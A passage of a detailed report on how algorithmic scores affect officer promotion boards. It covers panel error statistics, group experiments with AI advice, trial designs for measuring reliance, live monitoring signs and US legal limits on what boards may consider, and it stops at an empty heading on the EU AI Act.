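| Agreement is not proof | An experiment shows the problem, but not that this sentence solves it |

The sentence about agreement may well fail. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people treated related sources as independent confirmation even after being told that only independent support should count. Software could do more by revealing the score only when it differs from the member's rating by 2 points or more, so members never see a score that matches their own. Members who know the rule will still realise that a hidden score was fairly close to their rating, but they won't know how close.

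## How a shared score affects a panel's ratings and discussion

Layouts, explanations and warnings affect members individually, but a board combines its members' ratings. A shared score can make every member more accurate and still make the combined rating slightly less accurate, because the members' ratings all include the score's error.

### When better members make a worse board

Suppose five board members rate the same captain. Each rating equals the captain's true merit plus an error with a variance of 1, and the errors are independent. Averaging lets one member's overestimate cancel another's underestimate, so the board's average has an error variance of only 0.20. The score has an error variance of 0.64, so it is more accurate than any one member's rating but much less accurate than the board's average.

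If each member gives the score half the weight, the variance of a member's error falls to

0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 0.64 = 0.41

but the variance of the board's error rises to

0.5² × 0.20 + 0.5² × 0.64 = 0.21

Every rating now contains half of the score's error, and averaging can't cancel an error that all five members share.

*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) uses a theorem that explains why the score did not make the board's rating more accurate. A group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance between their ratings and the group's mean. The board's squared error was 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 without the score and 0.41 − 0.20 = 0.21 with it. The score reduced the members' average error by 0.59 but reduced their diversity by 0.60, so the board's error rose by 0.01.

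Staff can find the best weight for the whole board by using the single-reader formula with the board's variance in place of the reader's. The result is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.64), or about 0.24. Combining the score once with the board's average at that weight reduces the error variance to 0.15. The next table shows the error variance at several weights. Its last column assumes that members' errors correlate at 0.5.

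| Weight on the score | One member | Board, independent errors | Board, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

In this model, the best weight for a reader who decides alone to give the score is 0.61. If five independent board members all apply exactly that weight, the board's error variance is about a third higher than it would be with no score. Any weight more than twice the best one for the board also makes its error variance higher than having no score.

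The combined rating is mathematically the same whether each member gives the score a weight of 0.24 or staff add it afterwards at that weight. But staff can apply the weight exactly, while members would have to limit their reliance on a score that could make their own ratings more accurate, and some would limit it more than others.

Larger boards should give a score less weight if their members are independent. With 15 members, the average of their ratings has an error variance of about 0.07, and the best weight on the score is about 0.09. If all 15 give the score half the weight, the variance rises to 0.18.

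Real members' errors are not fully independent, because members have had similar careers and read the same inflated evaluations. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the average of five members' ratings has an error variance of 0.60, and the best weight for the score rises to about 0.48. Members who each give the score half the weight then do almost as well as possible. Doing so nearly halves the board's error variance, although it would slightly harm a board whose members were independent. An organisation can't tell from how often members agree whether their errors are correlated, since they may agree because they recognise the same merit.

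These figures also assume that errors average zero, that members are equally accurate, and that the score's errors are independent of theirs. The last assumption matters a great deal. If members' errors correlate at 0.5 with the score's and with each other's, the best weight is still about 0.45, but the board's error variance falls only from 0.60 to 0.51. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) likewise treats diversity between people and machines as one of two conditions for a team to outperform either alone. The other is that each is right more often when it is more confident.

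### Experiments with shared aids

Atwell and Twyman had 947 people estimate US inflation for November 2021 just before the official figure, 6.8 percent, came out. Some got no help, and others got one of three aids.

| Aid | Average estimate | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 2.75 |
| Federal Reserve summary | 6.6% | 0.04 |
| Chart from a predictive model | 8.1% | 1.76 |
| Chart of price components | 11.3% | 19.83 |

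A group that relied on a single aid could thus do very well or very badly, depending on the aid. The group's squared error was 1.38 when people chose their own aid, compared with 3.47 when the researchers assigned the aids at random. Choice kept many people away from the worst aid, but most chose the predictive model even though the Federal Reserve summary led to the best estimates.

In a second task, people given an aid were less accurate individually, but their average guess was more accurate. People guessed how many candies were in a bowl that held 488. Those who also saw the volumes of the bowl and of a candy had a larger average squared error than those without an aid (about 87,000 compared with 72,000), but their average guess was 510, while the unaided group's was 313. These groups had around 100 members who never spoke to each other, so random errors affected the average much less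 than they would on a board of five.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found a pattern closer to the board example. In their experiments, AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their answers more alike, and people lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked. In simulations based on these experiments, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Personalising the advice reduced the problem. A promotion board could hardly show each member a different score for the same officer, but it could show the score to only some members.

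Secret ballots stop members from copying each other, but they don't prevent this loss of independence, because five Air Force members who vote without speaking can still rely on the same score. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that AI adds a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult the same authoritative source.

### How a score can switch off the split rule

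Suppose one member would rate an officer 4 and another would rate the same officer 8. Under the rule that Gelder and colleagues describe, this is a split, which triggers a discussion. But if both members first see an algorithmic score of 6 and move halfway towards it, they enter 5 and 7, which are too close to trigger one.

The same thing can happen under the Air Force's 2-point rule. Ratings of 7 and 9 count as a split, but with a score equivalent to 8 they become 7.5 and 8.5, which are too close to count as one.

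If all members move their ratings a fraction *d* of the way towards the score, two members will end up 2 points apart only if they started 2 / (1 − *d*) points apart. When *d* is one half, that is 4 points, the full width of the Air Force's scale, so only initial ratings of 6 and 10 would still lead to a discussion.

With the five independent members in the example, the highest and lowest ratings would differ by at least 2 points on about 62 percent of files. If every member moved halfway to the score, that share would fall to about 4 percent. Rounding to half points and the limits of the scale would change both figures, and members with correlated errors would have fewer gaps this large to begin with, but the drop would still be steep.

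Some of those discussions would have achieved little. If the score is accurate, both members may have moved closer to the truth. But a wide gap between their ratings can also mean that one member saw something the other missed, and the panel can no longer see that from the final ratings.

A shared score can also create splits when members rely on it unequally. If two members would both give 7, but only one raises the rating to 9 after seeing a high score, they will have to discuss a disagreement that comes from the model, not the file. Software can avoid both problems by checking the provisional ratings for splits.

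### Groups that discussed AI advice

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three. Participants predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years, after seeing each defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Everyone practised on nine cases with feedback and then judged six more. Group members had to agree on an answer in a chatroom. COMPAS was right on only 57 percent of the cases in the pool the researchers drew from.

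| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Overruled it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the tool more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the remaining difference in correct predictions could easily be due to chance. With a more accurate tool, the same tendency might have helped the groups. Groups also had a smaller gap in accuracy between Black and White defendants (about 2 points, compared with 14 for individuals), so discussion had some benefit that doesn't show in the overall accuracy figure.

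The experiment included no groups without COMPAS, so groups might have agreed with its prediction more often than individuals did even if they had never seen it.

In the chat logs, some groups began by saying whether they agreed with the tool. Some members cited it to support an opinion they already held, and some groups used it to settle a deadlock. One participant wrote, "Let's just go with the machine." The study's design encouraged these uses, because a bot opened every chat with the tool's prediction and a group couldn't move on until everyone agreed. An Air Force board doesn't need consensus on a split, so its members have less reason to use a score as a tiebreaker.

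Agreement among advisers can add to the pressure to conform. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions with advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70 percent of the time. Three models helped more than one, but five were no better than three. People relied too much on the advice when the models largely agreed, and a single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform. The advisers were models, not colleagues, so this is indirect evidence about boards. Still, a board member who hears four colleagues praise an officer may count four independent opinions when all four are partly repeating the same score.

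### Who speaks first

The Navy's briefer speaks first and, according to Corbett, keeps speaking until all the votes are in. The procedure has no set point for challenging the briefer's grade, and the last voters may feel that their colleagues are waiting for them. During the crunch, the second reader sees the first reader's marks. Corbett expects these features to bias votes, but had planned and not yet conducted the interviews with board members that might test this.

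A score can influence members who never see it, through the briefer's grade. For example, if the briefer moves halfway towards the score and each voter gives the briefer's grade a weight of 0.6, the score has a weight of 0.3 in every vote. If the voters also see the score, they may treat the briefer's grade as independent support for it and count the score twice.

Adding voters does little to correct a shared error. One Navy board for promotion to lieutenant commander had 53 members. If reliance on the same briefing made their errors correlate at 0.5, the error variance of their average would be 51% of a single member's, compared with 60% for a board of five. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) makes the same general point that a larger crowd isn't necessarily wiser.

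The first speaker probably has more influence when they outrank the other members. Chiang's participants were strangers who appeared to each other as animal avatars, so none of them outranked the others. On a real board, a colonel may hesitate to contradict a general who opens by citing a candidate's high score. The Air Force doesn't let the board president vote or score, which removes one route for that influence, but the president's remarks can still sway members.

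### Facts that only one member noticed

Suppose four members give an officer 8. The fifth gives 6 after noticing, on the fourth page of an evaluation, that the officer's unit failed two inspections. The two-point gap triggers a discussion, and the others learn about the inspections. If everyone first sees an algorithmic score equivalent to 8, the fifth member may decide that the inspections can't matter much and enter 7. The one-point gap doesn't count as a split, so the board doesn't discuss it and the other four never learn about the inspections.

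Even when the panel discusses the candidates, such facts are at a disadvantage. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups often miss the best candidate when the facts in that candidate's favour are scattered among their members. Any member can bring up the score and the others will recognise it, but only one member can mention the inspections.

A score can also end a discussion too early. Members who disagree about a written evaluation can argue about what a particular sentence means, but a member who disagrees with a bare number has no such detail to discuss and can hardly show in two minutes that the model is wrong. Using the score as a tiebreaker is reasonable once members have compared what they found in the file and still can't choose, but it does more harm if they turn to it before anyone has mentioned the inspections.

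### Ways to protect the panel's judgment

Most of the remedies require each member to enter a provisional rating, which stays sealed until everyone has entered one. The board then has a record of its members' independent average and their disagreements, even if they later change their ratings. The organisation must also choose how to use the score in the decision. The next table compares the error variances of these choices for the same five members and the same score.

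| Procedure | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All five members give it half the weight | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| One member gives it half the weight | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| One member copies it | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Staff add it as a sixth ballot | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Staff add it once, at the best weight | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Adding the score once, after averaging the members' ratings, gives the best result in both columns, but staff need to know the variances and correlations to find the best weight. Counting the score as a sixth ballot doesn't require those estimates. This works nearly as well when members are independent, but gives the score too little weight when they think alike.

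Showing the score to only one member limits the effect of overreliance, because even if that member copies the score, it determines only a fifth of a five-member board's average. This protection disappears if the member is the briefer or tells the others the score, so the approach suits a board that votes in silence. The software should also pick a member at random for each file. Otherwise, one person's habits will decide how much the score counts.

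Research on combining separate judgments generally supports hiding the score from panel members while they rate. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. To test this, the researchers recombined more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets on topics such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, with an overall gain of 4.45 points.

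| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had seen the advice mostly kept their first answer, which helped them when the AI was wrong. The independent procedure was about 10 percentage points more accurate than showing people the advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. With those differences, the independent procedure is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time. The AI systems in these datasets were right 77 percent of the time, but a forecast of an officer's career may be much less reliable.

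The procedure needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studied the same procedure and found it up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among people, at 28 to 44 percent lower cost. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a related simulation with more than 40,000 medical diagnoses. People often knew the right diagnosis when the AI failed, and mixed groups of people and AI systems were the most accurate.

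All of these results come from combining separate answers by computer. No panel met, and the second person never knew that a case was in dispute. The results support counting a score as a separate judgment, but they can't show how five officers would behave in a room together.

A Navy board could adapt the procedure to its crunch by having a second member read the file whenever the briefer's grade and the score disagree. The second member would not see the grade, the score or the first reader's marks. But a model trained on past boards may make the same mistakes as the briefer, and if agreement between them settles the case, nobody else reads the file. The board should therefore keep its normal vote and use the procedure only to decide which files get a second reader.

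### Rules for the discussion

Members should discuss the file before they see the score, so it can't become the starting point. The two members whose sealed ratings are furthest apart could speak first, each naming the fact that most affected their rating and the page it is on. The chair could speak last, and members could then rate the file again before the software reveals the score or staff add it to the total. If the software reveals it, anyone who cites it should also name something in the file that supports it. These rules are judgments based on the mechanisms described above, and the group experiments didn't test them.

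Appointing someone to argue against the score has more direct support. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), people first predicted alone whether a defendant would reoffend. They then saw an AI prediction, discussed the case and voted again, with the majority deciding. Some groups had a chatbot that challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's majority opinion.

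A chatbot that argued against the AI and answered members' replies helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately, mainly on cases like those in the AI's training data. Chatbots that challenged the majority made no detectable difference. People who had debated the chatbot that argued against the AI performed best, but gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. Members' dislike of such a chatbot is therefore not enough reason for a board to drop it.

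Chiang and colleagues cite research in which dissent persuaded people more when the speaker believed it, so a human devil's advocate may be less effective. Sealed ratings can help the chair find a member who sincerely disagrees. If the board is about to follow the score, the chair can first call on the member whose sealed rating was furthest from it.

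## Testing how much weight the board gives the score

Sealed ratings also let an organisation measure how far the score changes its members' ratings. It first has to decide what result to expect. If it told members to move about a third of the way towards the score, the measured weight should be close to 0.33. If it adopted the rule for large differences, a score less than 2 points from a member's rating should have no effect.

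### Calculating the weight of advice

The weight of advice compares how far a member moved with how far away the score was:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (score − first rating)

If a board member first rates a captain 5 out of 10, then sees a score of 8 and settles on 6.5, the member has moved 1.5 points. The gap between the first rating and the score was 3 points, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the member kept the first rating, and a weight of 1 means the member adopted the score.

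If a member's first rating equals the score, the formula divides by zero, so staff should leave that file out of the average. If the first rating is 5 and the score is 8, a member who moves away from the score to 4 has a negative weight (−0.33), and one who overshoots to 9 has a weight of 1.33. If nobody recorded a first rating, as happens when the score appears before the file, staff can't calculate an individual member's weight. They can only estimate a weight for a group, by comparing its ratings with those that other members gave the same files without the score.

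Researchers often count negative weights as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) did so in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, noting that such values occur in less than 5 percent of cases. This practice can overstate the score's influence on a board whose members' ratings vary a little from one reading to the next. Suppose the score is 1 point above every first rating, and on a second look members move half a point up or down at random. The score has no influence, and the true average weight is 0. But the upward moves count as 0.5 and the downward moves as 0 instead of −0.5, so the reported average is 0.25. Staff should keep the negative values and report how often they occur.

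Rereading a file can also move a rating towards the score on its own. A member who gave a 5 after missing a good evaluation might give a 6 on the second reading, whether or not the screen showed a score of 8. The formula would still give the score a weight of 0.33. To correct for this, members should rate some files twice without ever seeing the score, and staff should subtract the change they find in those ratings.

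The average weight also depends on how far the scores are from the first ratings. In one of the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, 27 students each estimated 60 distances between European capitals. After each estimate, they saw one that supposedly came from another person but that a computer had set 5 to 75 percent above or below their own. When the advice was closest, students kept their first answer about 80 percent of the time. The weight they gave the advice rose quickly as it got further from their own estimate, then slowly declined. Two boards with the same attitude to a score could therefore have different average weights because one board's first ratings were closer to the score. Staff should report the weight separately for small and large gaps.

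The score can affect board members even when its weight is 0. The students became more confident when the advice was close to their own answer, even though they hardly changed it. A board member who wrongly gives an officer 8 and then sees a score of 8 may defend that rating harder in discussion. Asking members how confident they are before and after they see the score would show whether it made them more confident.

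### Why agreement is not reliance

Suppose a member's decision and the score place a candidate on the same side of the selection line in 80 percent of files when the score is hidden and 88 percent when the member can see it. The display accounts for only 8 points of that agreement, since the two would have agreed on 80 percent of files anyway. The 88 percent figure alone therefore doesn't show that the member copies the score.

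Those 8 points are still a large effect. Without the display, the member and the score would have disagreed on 20 files in every 100, and the display removed 8 of those disagreements, or 40 percent. If agreement had risen from 50 to 58 percent instead, the same 8 points would have been only 16 percent of the original disagreements. This is why Guo and colleagues define reliance only for cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's.

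The 40 percent is a net figure. If seeing the score also led the member to reject it on 2 of the 80 files where they would have agreed, the member must have switched to the score on 10 of the other 20. Provisional ratings can show the switches in each direction, which a comparison of agreement rates can't.

Even an exact reliance rate doesn't measure discrimination loss, which is the loss from following the score in the wrong cases. The table compares two invented boards. Each has 100 files on which members' first votes and the score disagree, and the score is right on 60 of them.

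| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the score when it was right (60 files) | 36 | 24 |
| Followed the score when it was wrong (40 files) | 4 | 16 |
| Share of disagreements settled in the score's favour | 40% | 40% |
| Correct final votes | 72 | 48 |

The two boards rely on the score equally often. If they had copied it every time, each would have cast 60 correct votes. Board A casts more than that, and Board B casts fewer.

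Guo and colleagues found a pattern like Board B's when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. People relied on the AI slightly too much, but this explained little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers to the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would hardly have helped. An organisation that measures only the overall rate of reliance could start a campaign against overreliance when its board members need to know where the score is weak.

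### A trial on closed files

It is safest to measure all this on files from an earlier year, whose results are already final. Gelder and colleagues note that some boards already score a handful of these files for practice. The Air Force Reserve's rules, in the U.S. Air Force's *Officer Promotion, Continuation and Selective Early Removal* (2003), required staff to keep ten benchmark records from each board where possible: the five lowest-scoring officers it selected and the five highest-scoring officers it did not. These would make good test files because they were all close to the selection cutoff. But the same rules required staff to destroy the score rosters once the results were approved, so a trial under such rules would have to collect new ratings.

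A trial could run as follows:

1. Staff choose closed files, remove names and results, and exclude anyone who sat on the original board.
2. Developers score the files with a version of the model trained only on earlier years. A model that has already learned from these officers' results would look too accurate.
3. Software assigns each member's files at random to one of three conditions: score hidden, score shown first, or score shown after a provisional rating. Across the whole panel, every file appears in all three.
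4. Staff replace some of the scores with wrong ones.
5. Members rate the files at their normal pace. The software records ratings, confidence and time, and asks for a second rating on some of the files with hidden scores.
6. Staff tell members afterwards which scores were wrong.

A trial must include some wrong scores, because if every score were good, blind copying would look like sound judgment. Some of the wrong scores should contain errors that a careful reader can find. For example, developers could calculate a score without an officer's last two evaluations, both of them poor. Members who check the file would have a reason to reject that score. If members can't detect an error from the file, you can't tell much about how carefully they read from the fact that they followed the score.

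Other wrong scores can be genuine scores shifted up or down at random. Suppose half the members see a file with a score of 8.5 and the other half see it with 7.0. If the first group's average rating is 7.90 and the second group's is 7.45, the 1.5-point difference in score has moved ratings by 0.45, which is a weight of 0.3 (0.45 / 1.5). This method works even when members see the score first and never record an independent rating. It also avoids a problem with genuine scores, which tend to be high for officers whom members would rate highly anyway.

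As with practice records, only a small share of the scores should be wrong, probably no more than one in five. Staff can tell members at the start that some scores are wrong, without saying which ones.

The trial should not replace the practice session just before a live board. Hanson describes that session as helping members to establish their own scoring standards, and false scores could distort those standards. Former board members would be better participants than current ones. If current members take part, they should practise again on files without false scores before they vote on a live board.

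### How many ratings the trial needs

Suppose staff want to detect a rise in agreement from 80 to 88 percent. A standard formula gives the number of ratings needed in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.80 and *p*₂ = 0.88, each condition needs 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1056) / 0.0064, or about 326, ratings. Three conditions need 978. Twenty members would each need to rate 49 files, which would take about two hours at two and a half minutes a file. Members of a five-member board would each need to rate 196 files, close to a full day's reading, and the result would be weak evidence about other members.

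This is a minimum, because the formula assumes the ratings are independent. A member who copies the score once will probably copy it again, so 20 ratings from one person are less informative than one rating from each of 20 people. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 80 to 84 percent, would take far more data, about 1,443 ratings in each condition.

The results for wrong scores will be less precise. If one score in five is wrong, each condition that shows scores will have only about 65 ratings of files with wrong scores. The trial could then reliably detect a difference between early and late display only if it were about 25 percentage points or more. An organisation that mainly wants to know which display protects members from errors should recruit more members instead of adding more wrong scores.

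### Choosing a yardstick

Promotion files don't come with a correct answer, so staff need a standard for judging whether the score a member followed was right or wrong. The original board's decision is the easiest standard to obtain, but it is often the worst. If developers trained the model to imitate past boards, its scores will tend to match those boards' decisions, and members who copy the scores will look accurate.

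Later performance would be a better yardstick, but staff would have it only for promoted officers.

For most trials, the best available standard is the average rating from a separate group of experienced readers who never see the score, though it can still contain mistakes that those readers share. Staff should set this standard before they look at the trial's results and exclude a participant's own ratings from it.

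An organisation can use the random shifts without a benchmark, because they measure only whether a different score produces a different rating. They can show that members give the score a weight of 0.3, but not whether 0.3 is too much.

Staff should also check that members' judgment could improve on the score in the trial. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of the two would have done little better than the AI alone. If the score is more accurate than members' unaided ratings on nearly every closed file, the trial can't show whether members know when to reject it.

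### When nobody's career is at stake

Members may behave differently in a trial than on a real board. Some will take less care because no officer will lose a promotion, and may copy the score to finish sooner. Others will read more closely than usual because they know the files contain traps. A two-hour session also can't reproduce the fatigue of reading the 180th file in a day, when members may be most tempted to rely on the score. These influences work in opposite directions, and no experiment described here measured their combined effect on a board.

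A trial is therefore better for comparing displays than for predicting the exact weight a real board will give the score. If members follow wrong scores twice as often when they see them first, the artificial setting probably can't explain the whole difference, because it was the same in every condition. But a weight of 0.3 in the trial could easily be 0.2 or 0.5 on a real board.

### What an organisation can randomise on a live board

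Showing false scores to a live board is an unacceptable way to test how much weight it gives the score, because it would knowingly harm candidates. The admissions trial avoided false scores for this reason. Even a falsely high score could do harm when places are limited, because it could take a place from someone else. False scores could also compromise the board's report. Under the Air Force Reserve's 2003 rules, members had to certify that they knew of no attempt to influence the recommendations improperly, which would be hard to reconcile with staff planting false scores.

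*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists "mystery shopping exercises" as an option for checking that human review is meaningful. In these exercises, a reviewer who disagrees with the AI gets deliberately misleading information. A selection board should do this only with closed files.

On live files, an organisation can randomise between options that it has good reason to think equally fair. For example, it can randomise which of two equally defensible models supplies the score, as in the admissions trial. This requires real doubt about which model is better. One of the university's models did slightly better in tests, but it was trained partly on older data that might have suited the coming year less well. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the design still had a real consequence for applicants whose less favourable score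 was displayed. An ethics board approved the trial, and the university's admissions leaders helped to design it.

An organisation with only one good model can randomise who sees its score and when, and should do so by member rather than by candidate. For each file, software could pick one of five members at random and hide the score from that member throughout. Every candidate would then get four ratings from members who saw the score and one from a member who didn't, so all candidates would compete under the same rules. A board with 1,000 files would collect 4,000 ratings with the score and 1,000 without it, enough to measure the score's effect every year. Members must not mention the score to each other before they vote.

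In such a trial, staff should compare the two groups' ratings rather than their promotions. Places are limited, so when a score helps one officer get promoted, another officer misses out, and the difference in promotions between the two groups would exaggerate the score's effect.

### Signs to watch in live use

Most organisations will also want warning signs they can check while a board is sitting. Each sign has a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one.

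| Sign | Innocent reading | Worrying reading | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member rarely overrides the score | The score was right on that member's files | The member copies it | Compare provisional and final ratings |
| Overrides mostly help or hurt one group of candidates | Members are correcting a fault in the score | Members are adding their own bias | Have others reread some of the files without the score |
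| Less time per file | Members have learned where to look | The score has replaced reading | Compare times for high, middle and low scores |
| Fewer splits | Members have come to apply similar criteria | The score has pulled their ratings together | Count splits in the provisional ratings |
| Ratings bunch at the score | Members and the model have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence | Members enter the number they see | Look for the same bunching where the score was hidden |

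Overrides can narrow or widen disparities between groups. Lee and colleagues describe a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose judgment reduced the gap between screen-in rates for Black and white children from 20 percent with the algorithm alone to 9 percent. They also describe a bail reform in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override the recommended default to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. An organisation therefore has to check the direction of overrides for each group as well as their number.

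Average reading times can hide files that reviewers barely read. *Meaningful human involvement*, an ICO report on automated recruitment, describes a hiring manager who reviews candidates marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. If a manager spends 3 minutes on each of 60 green candidates and 15 seconds on each of 40 red ones, the average is 1.9 minutes, close to an Air Force board's normal pace. Staff should calculate reading times and overrides separately for each score band.

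Splits normally become rarer as a board goes on, so staff should compare its fourth day with the fourth day of earlier boards, not with its own first day. If splits disappear only from the final ratings, the score is the likely cause. If they also disappear from the provisional ratings, members may be applying similar criteria or may have learned to guess the score.

A lack of bunching doesn't prove independence either, as Avery's results suggest. Some bunching will also occur by chance on a scale with half-point steps.

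### Why no override rate proves good oversight

Requiring members to override the score on a minimum share of files, such as 10 percent, would not show whether they rely on it appropriately, because the right rate depends on how often the score is wrong and whether members can tell. A member who overrides 10 percent of scores must be rejecting some good ones if only 3 percent are wrong, and is missing most of the bad ones if 30 percent are wrong.

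The override rate also leaves out which scores members reject, so it could be the same for a group that overrides inaccurate scores more often than accurate ones and a group that does the opposite. Lee and colleagues cite research on a child welfare hotline in which workers were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They cite another study in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

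Individual members' override rates also vary by chance. If members generally override the score in 20 percent of disagreements, a typical member with 40 disagreements could have a rate anywhere from about 8 to 32 percent. On a board of 15, there is roughly an even chance that at least one member will fall outside that range by luck alone.

A low override rate is a reason to look at a member's work, but it doesn't by itself show that the member did anything wrong. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), a summary of the regulator's early guidance, says that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. By that standard, agreement alone isn't enough to flag a member. The same summary says that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for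 overriding the system. A league table of override rates could undermine that confidence, because members might fear being penalised for a high rate or a low one.

The regulator's audit guidance asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. A board should also sample the files on which members followed the score, because an override log doesn't record the errors that members accepted. Another reader could rate 50 of those files without seeing the score, half of them from below the selection line. If that reader often disagrees with the original votes and can point to the page that explains why, the members probably relied on the score too much, whatever their override rate.

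## Meeting the legal requirements for human review

The legal test for whether a board has exercised its own judgment depends on the jurisdiction. US military law limits what an officers' board may see and requires its members to reach certain findings themselves. Under European and British data protection law, the test is whether a person took a real part in the decision. New York City's test is how much weight the score carries compared with other criteria. Discrimination law applies whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. The same procedure can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

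### What a US officers' board may see

An officers' promotion board works from a closed list. Section 615 of title 10, in the U.S. Code's *Information furnished to selection boards*, allows it four kinds of information about a particular officer:

- information in the officer's official personnel file
- other information that the Secretary of the service finds substantiated, relevant and capable of materially affecting the deliberations
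- anything the officer properly sends to the board
- a "factual summary" of any of these, prepared by administrative staff to help the board

A score has to fit one of these descriptions. The service must also make the information available to all members and put it in the board's record. This rules out, or at least makes legally risky, some statistically attractive designs, such as hiding the score from one randomly chosen member. Showing the score to everyone after they have entered provisional ratings is easier to defend, because the section doesn't specify when members must receive a summary. It does require that they have adverse information, such as the findings of an investigation, at every stage, including when they rate the file.

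Members must also reach the result themselves. The oath that Gelder and colleagues quote requires impartiality and attention to "the special fitness of officers". Under section 616, a board may recommend an officer only if a majority of members recommend the promotion and find the officer fully qualified and among the best qualified. A score added as a sixth ballot could change the order of merit, but it couldn't count toward that majority. If members approved whatever list the totals produced, their findings would be open to doubt.

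The Department of Defense's *DoD Commissioned Officer Promotion Program Procedures* (2020), better known as Instruction 1320.14, also requires members to certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the board carefully considered the records of each officer whose name it received. Neither the statute nor the instruction sets a minimum reading time or mentions machine learning. Congress amended section 615 in 2019, 2021 and 2023, so a service should check the current statute and instruction before each board.

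### Is a prediction a summary?

Instruction 1320.14 lets boards consider "automated computer summaries of information" in an officer's official record. The clause dates from 2013, and the 1996 version had no similar clause. Gelder and colleagues list several possible readings of "summary", each broader than the last, and acknowledge that their scenario goes well beyond current practice. The last column of the table is a judgment, since the instruction gives no test.

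| What members see | What it requires besides the officer's own file | Fit with "summary" |
|---|---|---|
| "Two command tours, four top ratings in five evaluations" | Nothing | Good |
| "More command time than 69 percent of this year's candidates" | Files of other officers before the board | Arguable |
| "Stronger record than the average of the last five cohorts" | Files of officers no longer before the board | Weak |
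| "71 percent chance of qualifying for command" | Earlier officers' files and their later careers | Poor |

A defender of the broad reading could argue that a percentile is as much a fact as a count of tours, and that boards exist to compare officers. The model also starts from the same files that a staff officer would summarize in a paragraph.

The narrow reading rests on the statute, which permits a *factual* summary, and the instruction can't permit more than the statute does. A reader can check a summary against its source, but can't check a prediction of 71 percent against a captain's file, because the figure also depends on what happened to other people. For predictions, the narrow reading seems the better one. The case is less clear for comparisons, since the board may already have every file behind them. But a ranking by predicted outcome is only as factual as the prediction.

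A service could also present the score as "other information", but the Secretary would have to find it "substantiated", which is awkward for a forecast, and the officer would have to receive notice, a copy and a reasonable chance to comment. Alternatively, it could put the score in the official file, whose contents the Secretary defines, though the Secretary of Defense must approve in writing any supplementary service regulations on what boards receive. The cleanest solution would be for Congress to permit predictions explicitly.

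The service may have to show officers the score even if it calls the score a summary. Section 615's comment procedure doesn't cover summaries, but the Department of Defense has a general policy that officers must be able to review and comment on anything a board receives about them from outside the official file. A score calculated from the file but never stored in it seems to fall under that policy.

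The model must also leave out facts that board members are not allowed to consider. These include marital status, religion, volunteer service and participation in the Career Intermission Program, which lets people leave active duty for a time. The model could detect a career break from a gap in dates even if no one enters it as an input. Leaving the score blank for officers with a career break, because the model is less accurate for them, could also draw attention to the break. The software should therefore show all missing scores the same way, whatever the reason.

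### The EU AI Act

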